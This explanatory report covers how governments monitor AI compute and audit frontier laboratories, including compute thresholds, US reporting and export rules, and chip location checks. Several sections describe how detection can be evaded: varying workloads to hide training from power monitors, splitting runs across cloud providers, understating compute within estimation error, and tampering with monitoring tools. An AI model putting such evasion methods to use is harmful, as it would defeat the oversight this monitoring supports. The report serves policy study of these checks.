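# Government monitoring of AI compute and software, and what audits do to safety spending at AI laboratories

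## Compute, software and audits: what a government could check

Governments monitor artificial intelligence by collecting evidence, directly or through others acting for them, about who holds large amounts of computing power, what they train with it, and how they build and test the resulting software. Lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and China have passed or proposed rules for such monitoring, and some of the newer rules also require AI developers to pay for outside audits. How much could governments see under these rules? What do audits cost a laboratory, and do they change what it spends on safety? Would the public have good reason to trust the result?

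What a government could check depends on how a model is made. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. During training, the developer runs vast amounts of data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve its output. Inference means running a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Deployment means making the model available for use, either to customers or only to the company's own staff. All of this takes compute, meaning processing power and the chips that supply it. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. A large number of chips is therefore, on its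 own, weak evidence of a large training run.

### Why governments start with compute

AI software is hard to count and guard. Once someone has published an algorithm or stolen a set of weights, it is easy to copy, and a single copy of a model runs on so few chips that outsiders have little hope of finding it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) therefore argued that regulators should look at chips, and at development before deployment. Chips are physical objects with published specifications. Their holders can keep others from using them, and two users cannot use the same processing power at once. Training the most capable models, known as frontier training, takes tens of thousands of chips in buildings that need their own large supplies of power and cooling.

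Few companies make or own the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five makers (Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei) account for the vast majority of dedicated AI computing power. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the compute in Epoch AI's data at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, though the data do not cover every owner. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use, so a regulator could learn a good deal about these two leading developers from their cloud providers.

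However, how easily a government can observe an AI system is a poor guide to how dangerous the system is. Sastry and colleagues concede that some specialised models, including military ones, could pose major risks while using little compute. They also concede that monitoring can expose personal data and trade secrets, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone.

### Measuring a training run

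The most direct way to size a training run is to multiply out what the hardware did. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for companies that provide general-purpose models, gives the formula as

C = N × H × U × L

where N is the number of chips, H the peak number of operations per second for each chip, U the share of that peak which the chips achieve in practice, and L the length of the run in seconds. The result, C, is a number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them a single arithmetic step.

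Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of about 10^15 operations per second, and xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100s by July 2024, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) for the European Commission's research centre. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of a 10^15 peak, a cluster of that size performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. It would reach 10^25 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days, and 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

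Lawmakers use those two totals as compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which legal duties begin. The EU's AI Act uses the lower one, and American lawmakers have favoured the higher. The share of peak is the least certain input to the calculation. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models, so the 29 days could be as many as 58 or as few as 19. Both thresholds are within reach of a leading developer. Epoch AI's median estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, and the cluster in the example would be about 6% of that.

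A second method estimates training compute from the model. For the common type of language model, compute is roughly 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens (word fragments in the training data). This gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and a more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25. According to Erben and colleagues, the hardware and model methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two.

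The European Commission lets companies choose how to estimate training compute, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate within 30%. A developer could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith after a run that used more than 10^25. Total compute also doesn't determine what a model can do, because better algorithms keep getting more out of the same compute.

### Four places to look

A state can gather evidence at four points: the chip, the data centre or cloud account, the training run, and the model with its code and records.

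Sales records and registers show who bought AI chips, how many they bought and of which type. A method for confirming location would also show where the chips are now. Someone would still have to measure what a chip is computing, and for whom. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tried to do that by comparing the electric current a chip draws with reference recordings of the work its operator has declared. In one setting, hidden training, honest training and work unrelated to AI all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, so the score could not distinguish them. The monitor also failed when the reference recordings themselves contained training, so an inspector would need to know that the recordings were genuine.

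A data centre's power draw gives better evidence, because chips in a large training run work in step and theower use of the whole building rises and falls with each round of calculation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for that rhythm in simulated power data from a cluster whose operator had declared only inference. With a meter that took at least two readings a second, their method caught at least 96% of the training runs that the operator made no attempt to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They then tested eight ways of hiding training, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per round succeeded. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale training, this variation also required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same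 result. The detection rates come from simulation and could well be worse in a working data centre with many tenants.

A regulator could learn more from a cloud company's records than from a power meter. For billing and maintenance, the company already records which customer has how many chips, how they are connected, and for how long. Erben and colleagues point out that a regulator could use this to work out the largest run a customer might have carried out, though not the exact size of any run that took place. A customer could try to avoid detection by splitting the work between several cloud companies. Regulators may also miss some sites altogether. Sastry and colleagues mention data centres underground or inside other industrial plants, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that violators might keep small secret data centres even under an international agreement.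 EU officials would need foreign help to inspect most data centres, because about 75% are outside Europe.

Evidence about a training run comes mainly from the developer, who can report the total compute, hardware, dates and purpose before training starts. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the regulator once they have committed the chips, a few days to two weeks ahead. To test a declaration, officials can estimate the compute used from the hardware and from the model, then compare the two estimates with each other and with the electricity bill. A mismatch of more than tenfold would be evidence of a breach. However, a developer who understated a run by a factor of three could blame ordinary estimation error, and one who supplied consistent false figures would pass. If nobody declares a run, officials have to look for evidence of it in the chips and buildings.

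The fourth point, the model with its code and records, is the only one where anyone can learn what a system is capable of and whether its safeguards work. But an examiner may look at the wrong version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company may keep dozens of versions, such as research models, previews for partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. A clean finding on the flagship is little evidence about the rest. It also goes out of date quickly, because a new filter setting or a newly connected tool can change a system's behaviour while the weights stay the same.

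The closer officials get to the model, the more trade secrets they see, so much of the research aims at methods that reveal little. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, says monitoring should ideally distinguish training from inference without being overly invasive. It adds that if rival states did not trust such methods, they might have to let each other see all the work on their chips, or switch the chips off in front of inspectors.

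### Kinds of check

In public debate, people tend to call all of these checks audits. Reporting is the weakest form, because the government only records what the developer tells it. In an inspection, officials or their agents examine a building, a server log or a set of documents themselves. A model evaluation tests the system, for example to see whether it can write working code for a cyberattack.

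In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether the developer followed the law and its own safety framework, which is its published plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. In an adequacy assessment, the assessor also judges whether the safeguards are good enough, whatever the framework says. For example, if a framework promises a test for dangerous biological knowledge every six months, a compliance auditor checks that the tests took place on time. An adequacy assessor may conclude that six months is far too long, or that the test was too easy. A company with an undemanding framework will find the compliance audit easy to pass.

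The wording of a statute can determine whether auditors check a company against its own promises or against an outside standard. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines acceptable mitigation as mitigation adequate to ensure that a frontier model's expected benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. No one can apply that test just by checking whether a company kept its promises. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check the company's claims and also measure its practices against regulations and the best practice in the industry.

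### How sure an auditor can be

Two auditors may reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which rank audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. Brundage has a stake in the idea. He is a former policy chief at OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had launched AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for independent audits. The scale is still useful for comparing laws because it ties each level of confidence to a specific kind of access.

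| Level | Length | Access the auditor needs | What can still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on and off; a small set of internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial view of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of compute use; full safety documentation; staff interviews | Faults in areas outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
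| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, weights included; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring tools themselves; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all hardware; several independent teams; unannounced visits | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

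At AAL-1, the auditor mostly believes what the company says. A typical finding would be that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. Fortune likened this level to the outside testing that laboratories already use, and Brundage and colleagues say one of its first examples is a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Even AAL-1 goes beyond usual practice, because at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. At AAL-2, the auditor also repeats some of the company's own tests and confirms that the model being tested is the one the public gets. This guards against carelessness and cherry-picked results but does little to stop a company determined to deceive.

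The upper levels depend on the hardware evidence described earlier. An AAL-3 auditor should be able to state that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. This requires compute accounting, a reliable record of what all the company's chips were doing. At the lower levels, the auditor has to trust what the company says about its training runs. AAL-4 is meant for cases where the other side assumes cheating, such as an agreement between the United States and China.

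In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 was possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but both dates were very uncertain and depended on large investments beginning soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the leading edge. By these estimates, no auditor could yet meet the requirements of a law that promised the public proof against deception.

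### Assurance spending and safety spending

Higher-level audits cost more and create more work inside the company. This is all assurance spending, which is money spent on proving that safeguards exist. It includes audit fees, documentation and the hours that staff spend with auditors. Safety spending is the money, staff and compute used to reduce the risk itself, through testing, security and safety research.

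Some costs count as both assurance and safety spending. When an auditor reruns a test whose result the laboratory already knew, the laboratory is paying for assurance. If the auditor finds a new way around a safeguard and the company's engineers repair it, the repair is safety spending, and the search that led to it arguably counts as either. Tamper-evident logs help protect weights from theft and also give the auditor a record to rely on. A company's published "safety" budget may combine the two, so it can grow after an audit law even if the whole increase goes to assurance. Where the same few engineers do both kinds of work, preparing for auditors may even take time away from safety research.

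## Reporting large training runs and cloud customers to the United States government

Reporting is the weakest of these checks, and the United States started with it. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing very capable AI models and from anyone with a very large computing cluster. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

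The order targeted "dual-use foundation models", meaning general models with at least tens of billions of weights that could seriously endanger security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Nobody can tell whether an unfinished model will fit that description, so the order also set numerical thresholds. A developer had to report a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100 chips calculating with 16-bit numbers, or about half as many with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast.

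A president needs a statute to impose duties like these on private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is meant to keep American industry able to supply the national defence. It lets the president demand reports, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. It also expressly allows him to gather information for studies of the country's industrial base. The Commerce Department gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls.

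### What developers would have filed

BIS began with a compulsory survey in January 2024. By September it had received initial responses from major developers and compute providers, according to *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. BIS then proposed to make the reporting a standing requirement, in a Federal Register notice (2024). It would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the country. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

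A company would have emailed BIS on the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing any training run or cluster it planned for the next six months that was above the thresholds. BIS would have sent back questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify an unclear one. After its last reportable activity, the company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

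The questions had to cover the training and its protection against sophisticated attackers, the ownership and security of the weights, the results of red-team tests, and anything else relevant to safety or national security. BIS was particularly interested in tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, influence events, or copy itself. The proposal gave BIS no power to approve a run or delay a release. It also didn't provide for inspections, although the Defense Production Act would have allowed them.

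In January 2024, Commerce published a separate proposal for cloud companies. It would have required American companies that rent out computing power to verify each foreign customer's identity and record the customer's name, address, means of payment, contact details and IP addresses. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had the same duty. If a provider learned that a foreign customer might be training a large model that could be used for cyberattacks, it would have had 15 days to tell Commerce. The proposal relied on emergency economic powers and Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021 because foreign hackers were renting American servers.

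### One training run under the two proposals

Suppose both rules had been in force by early 2025, and an American developer planned a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 120,000 rented H100s in Texas. At 40% of peak speed, the run would take 72 days, from 1 June to 12 August.

The developer notifies BIS by 15 April. If the cluster is new, the cloud company that owns it also files. BIS sends its questions within a week and receives the answers by late May. Before training starts, an official knows who is training, roughly how much compute the run will use, where the cluster is and how the company says it will protect the weights. The official hasn't seen the training data, the code or the weights, and has no measurement of the run to check the company's figures against.

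The test results arrive much later, because the developer can't test the finished model before mid-August. Its next filing is due on 15 October, and it has 30 days to answer BIS's questions, so it may not submit the results until late November. It could have released the model in September, or used it internally, without breaking the rule. A developer that settled its plans just after the April deadline could have started training on 20 April, finished on 1 July, and sent its first notice on 15 July.

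If the developer is instead a Chinese company that has no American branch and rents the same chips from abroad, it isn't a "covered U.S. person" and files nothing. The cluster's owner still reports the cluster to BIS, and the cloud provider has to identify the customer and report the training. Of the two proposals, only the cloud one would have required anyone to tell the government which foreign companies were training large models in the United States.

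### After the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finished the reporting rule meant to carry it out. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024. The cloud proposal was also unfinished. Its customer checks were based on an older order from 2021, but its duty to report AI training came from the order Trump revoked.

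The 10^26 threshold outlasted the order. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of AI laws through June 2026, finds that American state bills took their compute thresholds from it. The report also describes a June 2026 executive order under which companies may voluntarily give the federal government access to their models before release.

Export controls became the federal government's main way to learn who uses large amounts of compute. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and issued guidance instead, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises. Under the guidance, if a supplier's chips or services would help a data centre train models for a Chinese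 company, the supplier should treat this as a warning sign of possible military-intelligence or weapons use. In January 2026, BIS also made checks on customers and remote users a condition of selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains.

### The interim rule of November 2026

None of this clearly stopped Chinese companies from renting chips they were not allowed to buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced AI chips while data centres there sold computing time to China.

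BIS announced a response on 15 November 2026 and put the text on public display the next day. The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 19 November and took effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies now, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may change it.

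The main provision covers advanced chips and servers bound for data centres outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 units of "aggregate TPP" to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold.

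If the Chinese developer moves its run from Texas to a data centre in Malaysia, the company selling servers to that data centre has to ask who the centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can clear up the doubt. The rule also covers an intermediary that trains models on behalf of a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If the chips are already in Malaysia, the operator needs a licence before it starts serving the developer above the threshold. An operator that was already doing so when the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

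This control exempts only data centres that provide computing power solely for a commercial recommender system, such as software that ranks posts or products, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Separately, most advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their use. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month what it shipped, how much and to whom. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list of destinations, with an exception for certain approved entities.

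BIS sees less of the developer's work under the interim rule than it would have seen under the 2024 proposal. It gets licence applications, recommender filings and monthly shipment reports, and it can ask sellers for their customer checks. Nobody has to report how much compute a training run used or how the model did in safety tests. The rule also leaves out data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported, so it does not cover the Chinese developer if it keeps using a data centre in Texas. The cloud proposal that would have identified the developer never took effect.

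BIS also claims that part of the ban has applied since 2023, because the rules have required a licence since then to supply chips to a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power. It wants companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call such claims about past arrangements contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the text does not specify which prohibition the 90-day licences are meant to lift.

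BIS has to enforce the rule but did not write it. BIS (2026) attributed the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. BIS decides licences case by case, so any doubts it has about the rule could affect those decisions.

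### Is training compute a good trigger?

The rules' limits differ widely. The table gives each limit as a number of H100s, along with the training compute those chips would deliver in 90 days at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed.

| Limit | H100s | Training compute in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal: cluster of 10^20 operations per second | about 101,000 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| AI Diffusion Rule: 26,900,000 TPP per customer per year without a licence | about 1,700 | 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
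| Interim rule: 12,000,000 TPP | 758 | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |

A run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years at the interim rule's limit. The rule's drafters evidently meant to cover much smaller projects than Biden's officials did, and algorithmic progress gives them a reason. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language model performance halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP when Biden signed his order would have taken about 4 × 10^24 three years later at Epoch AI's rate, and less than 2 × 10^24 at Amodei's. Both figures are rough, and Amodei has a stake in the subject.

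The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, trained its V3 model, the basis of the R1 reasoning model it released in January 2025, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, estimated from the model's active weights and training tokens. An American company could have trained V3 thirty times, in separate runs, without filing a report under the 2024 proposal. If a Chinese company rented the same chips abroad, they would be well over the interim rule's limit.

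Developers also use more compute after initial training than they did in 2023. xAI indicated when it presented Grok 4 in July 2025 that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, had taken about as much compute as the initial training. The 2024 proposal defined training broadly enough to include reinforcement learning, but the trigger was a single run above 10^26, and there was no rule for adding runs together. A developer could have used 7 × 10^25 for initial training and 6 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, 1.3 × 10^26 in total, and argued that it had nothing to report.

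Training thresholds don't count compute spent on running models, even though a model may solve harder problems when it is allowed to reason for longer. They also don't count compute used to generate training data with another model. The 2024 cluster threshold would have covered some of this gap by making owners report large clusters regardless of their use, but BIS would have learned only that the clusters existed.

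An American developer that split a run between providers would still have had to report it, because the threshold counted operations wherever they took place, but splitting would have made a failure to report harder to catch. Under the interim rule, splitting can also change the legal position. BIS adds up the computing power that restricted companies get from "linked data centers", which share work and resources as a unified whole. It is less clear whether sites count as linked when a customer rents them from unrelated operators and connects them itself. If they don't, five operators just under the limit could together supply 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, before any loss from slow connections. A run of 10^26 would take 43 operators, which would be far harder to arrange and to hide.

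Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these points. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute should serve as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and that the safeguards each model needs should depend on tests of the model. Developers can estimate compute before training begins, when a model's capabilities can't yet be tested. Outsiders can check the estimate, and a high threshold exempts small companies.

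This is a good answer to the complaint that compute is a crude measure of danger, but it is less persuasive for models below the threshold, because a model the filter misses never gets a closer look. Lawmakers have tried to compensate by adding other tests. CSIS notes that American state bills often combine compute with training cost or the developer's revenue, and that the EU can designate smaller models directly. The 2024 proposal let Commerce revise its thresholds, but BIS expected the revisions to limit how many companies had to report, which suggests it meant to raise the thresholds. Raising them would account for growing training budgets, but better algorithms are a reason to lower them.

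### Privacy, trade secrets and legal authority

The customer checks raise the most serious privacy problem. To find its foreign customers, a cloud company has to check where all its customers come from, and nearly all of them have nothing to do with frontier AI. Supporters can reply that banks have long identified their customers, that cloud companies already keep billing records, and that Commerce would have received reports only on large training runs. That is a fair defence of the reports, but a much weaker one of the identity files on everyone else. The interim rule applies only to large amounts of computing power, but it gives the customer information to chip sellers, who may have commercial reasons to want it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle suppliers and operators to all the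 information they now need to request.

Trade secrets were a bigger worry under the 2024 proposal. A competitor could learn a lot from reports of future training runs, and a thief could use descriptions of how a company guards its weights. BIS called the information extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to store it. The Defense Production Act forbids officials to publish it unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm the national defence. Under the proposal, companies would describe their models and how they protect them, but would not have to hand over the weights. These safeguards limit disclosure by officials, but they would not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking into a file that held the training plans of every leading American laboratory.

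The legal objection to the 2024 proposal was that a law about defence production is a poor basis for supervising AI safety. BIS replied that military equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, that the armed forces could not rely on untested models, and that the Act expressly allows studies of the industrial base. The power to conduct such studies covers questions about how many companies are building large models and how reliable those models are. It less clearly supports a permanent duty to report whether commercial models can copy themselves, though BIS argued that the defence industry had to prepare for enemies who would use such models. The order was revoked before any court ruled on the question.

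The interim rule has a weaker legal basis. BIS had earlier advised companies that its export rules didn't cover selling computing power, because the seller sends the customer no goods, software or technology. BIS also backed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over such services, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale therefore doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule. In the rule's favour, most of its provisions are about hardware. The licence applies to the chips and servers, and if an operator switches them to a prohibited use, BIS treats the switch as a transfer of the hardware within the country. That argument is strongest for new shipments and weakest for chips that an operator imported lawfully years ago and has never moved.

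*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers want to add chip controls to the annual defence bill. One candidate, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would bar companies for good from selling China the top tier of chips or renting it out to Chinese users over the internet. Another, the Chip Security Act, concerns the chips' physical location.

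## Tracking where AI chips are: the Chip Security Act

An export licence names a buyer and a destination, but the American government has few ways to find out where a chip goes after delivery. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A distributor or shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally. Someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000 that go directly into a data centre.

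Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of such diversion. On 1 December 2026, under oath, he accepted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

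The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require some way of checking where exported AI chips are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a matching bill in the House. Both are Republicans, but the bill also has Democratic cosponsors, including Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips.

### What the bill requires

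The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is the fullest guide to the bill's likely terms. Huizenga filed this version, dated 28 June, for the annual defence bill. It covers data-centre AI chips such as Nvidia's H100, and computers that contain them. It leaves out ordinary processors, network switches, chips not designed or marketed for data centres, and every chip inside the United States. The duty applies when a company exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so chips already abroad that stay where they are appear to fall outside it.

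Each covered chip would need a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted it to a country under an American arms embargo, or to any other country Commerce names. The text lists three ways of doing this:

- **Site inspection.** Someone periodically audits or counts the chips at the customer's approved site.
- **Formal statement.** A company with an American headquarters, or another body that Commerce considers reliable, periodically attests that all the chips are accounted for. An American company must also certify that it has continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.
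- **Signal from the chip.** The chip answers a message from a trusted server, and the time it takes to answer shows roughly how far away it can be.

Commerce could accept other methods or combinations, and could ask for different ones from different regions or companies.

The original bill would have required anyone with an export licence to tell Commerce promptly about credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or showed signs of tampering. Under the June text, Commerce "may" require a report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, but only after companies have had a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism.

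Commerce would, however, gain wider powers to collect information. It could keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. The original bill let it demand the information for this record only from licence holders, but the June text lets it demand this from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the exported chips.

The June text also lets Commerce waive any requirement after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments. Commerce would first have to find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security. It would also have to find that its other export powers had failed to deal with large numbers of foreign chips outside the rules. The text joins these conditions with "and", so Commerce should have to meet all of them. Congress would get a quantitative justification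 at least 30 days before the waiver.

### Would chips have to carry tracking technology?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

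News reports disagreed about what the committee had passed. Asianet Newsable, working from a press release by the House's China committee, reported that the bill mandates location verification. ZDNet Korea, drawing on Bloomberg, reported that the bill does not require companies to install tracking technology or a remote shut-off, and that it accepts existing security practices. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) says that Commerce must establish "chip security mechanisms" and mentions location verification only in a quotation from the China committee's chairman.

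The bill's wording changed considerably between the version first introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), and the June amendment. An intermediate draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), shows when some of the changes appeared.

| | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an exported chip needs | To be "outfitted" with location verification | A mechanism that permits location verification | A mechanism that shows whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
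| Deadline for Commerce | 180 days | One year | One year, with a study first |
| Inspections and statements | Not mentioned | Accepted | Accepted |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Compulsory for licence holders | Compulsory for licence holders | Commerce decides |
| Waiver | None | Possible if a rule extending controls to foreign-made chips has failed | Possible on the conditions above |

Under the June text, every covered export needs some mechanism, but Commerce could accept regular inspections from one operator and formal statements from another. Both March reports could be right if a person counting chips in a building qualifies as location verification. ZDNet Korea better describes what a chipmaker would have to build. Senator Elizabeth Warren's December summary, that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged", is stronger than anything in the June text.

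The Act also gives Commerce discretion by requiring the mechanisms to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law is enacted. If Commerce accepts the industry's claim that signals from chips are not ready, it can leave them out of the first rules and reconsider them in a review due within two years.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Satellite navigation is a poor way to track AI chips, because the signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Signal delay avoids both problems. It depends on a secret key inside the chip, which modern AI chips can use to prove their identity. A check has four steps:

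1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The number is new each time, so nobody can record an old answer and replay it.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature, which shows that the answer came from the right key.
4. The server works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

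The calculation in the last step is

d = v × t ÷ 2

where d is the greatest possible distance, v the speed of the signal and t the round-trip time. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, or 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its answer after 10 milliseconds. The signal had at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 km away. Shenzhen, where market vendors have openly sold H100s, is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, and an answer from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. The chip can't be in Shenzhen. Even a radio link at the full speed of light would raise the limit only to 1,500 km.

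The chip is probably much closer than the limit, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign the number. These delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A smuggler can add more delay but can't make the chip seem closer than it is, because its answer can't travel faster than light.

A slow answer is harder to interpret. If a busy network delays the answer from a chip that hasn't been moved to 30 milliseconds, the chip could be anywhere within 3,000 km, an area that includes Shenzhen. The check then fails to confirm the chip's location, but it doesn't show that anyone moved it. The method also works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there would need an answer within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule China out. Using several landmarks can narrow the area, but not to a single address.

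A chip that is switched off or disconnected cannot respond to the check. The check also relies on the key staying inside the chip, because anyone who extracted the key could respond from another machine in the expected location.

Even a successful location check doesn't show what a chip is computing or who is using it. The result for a chip in Malaysia is the same whether it is ranking products for a shop or training a frontier model, and whether or not a Chinese company is renting it. The interim rule on rented compute addresses the rental problem.

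### The dispute over feasibility and cost

Chipmakers' trade groups have opposed the bill from the start. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, and other trade groups told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the tracking requirements were burdensome and asked for a full technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

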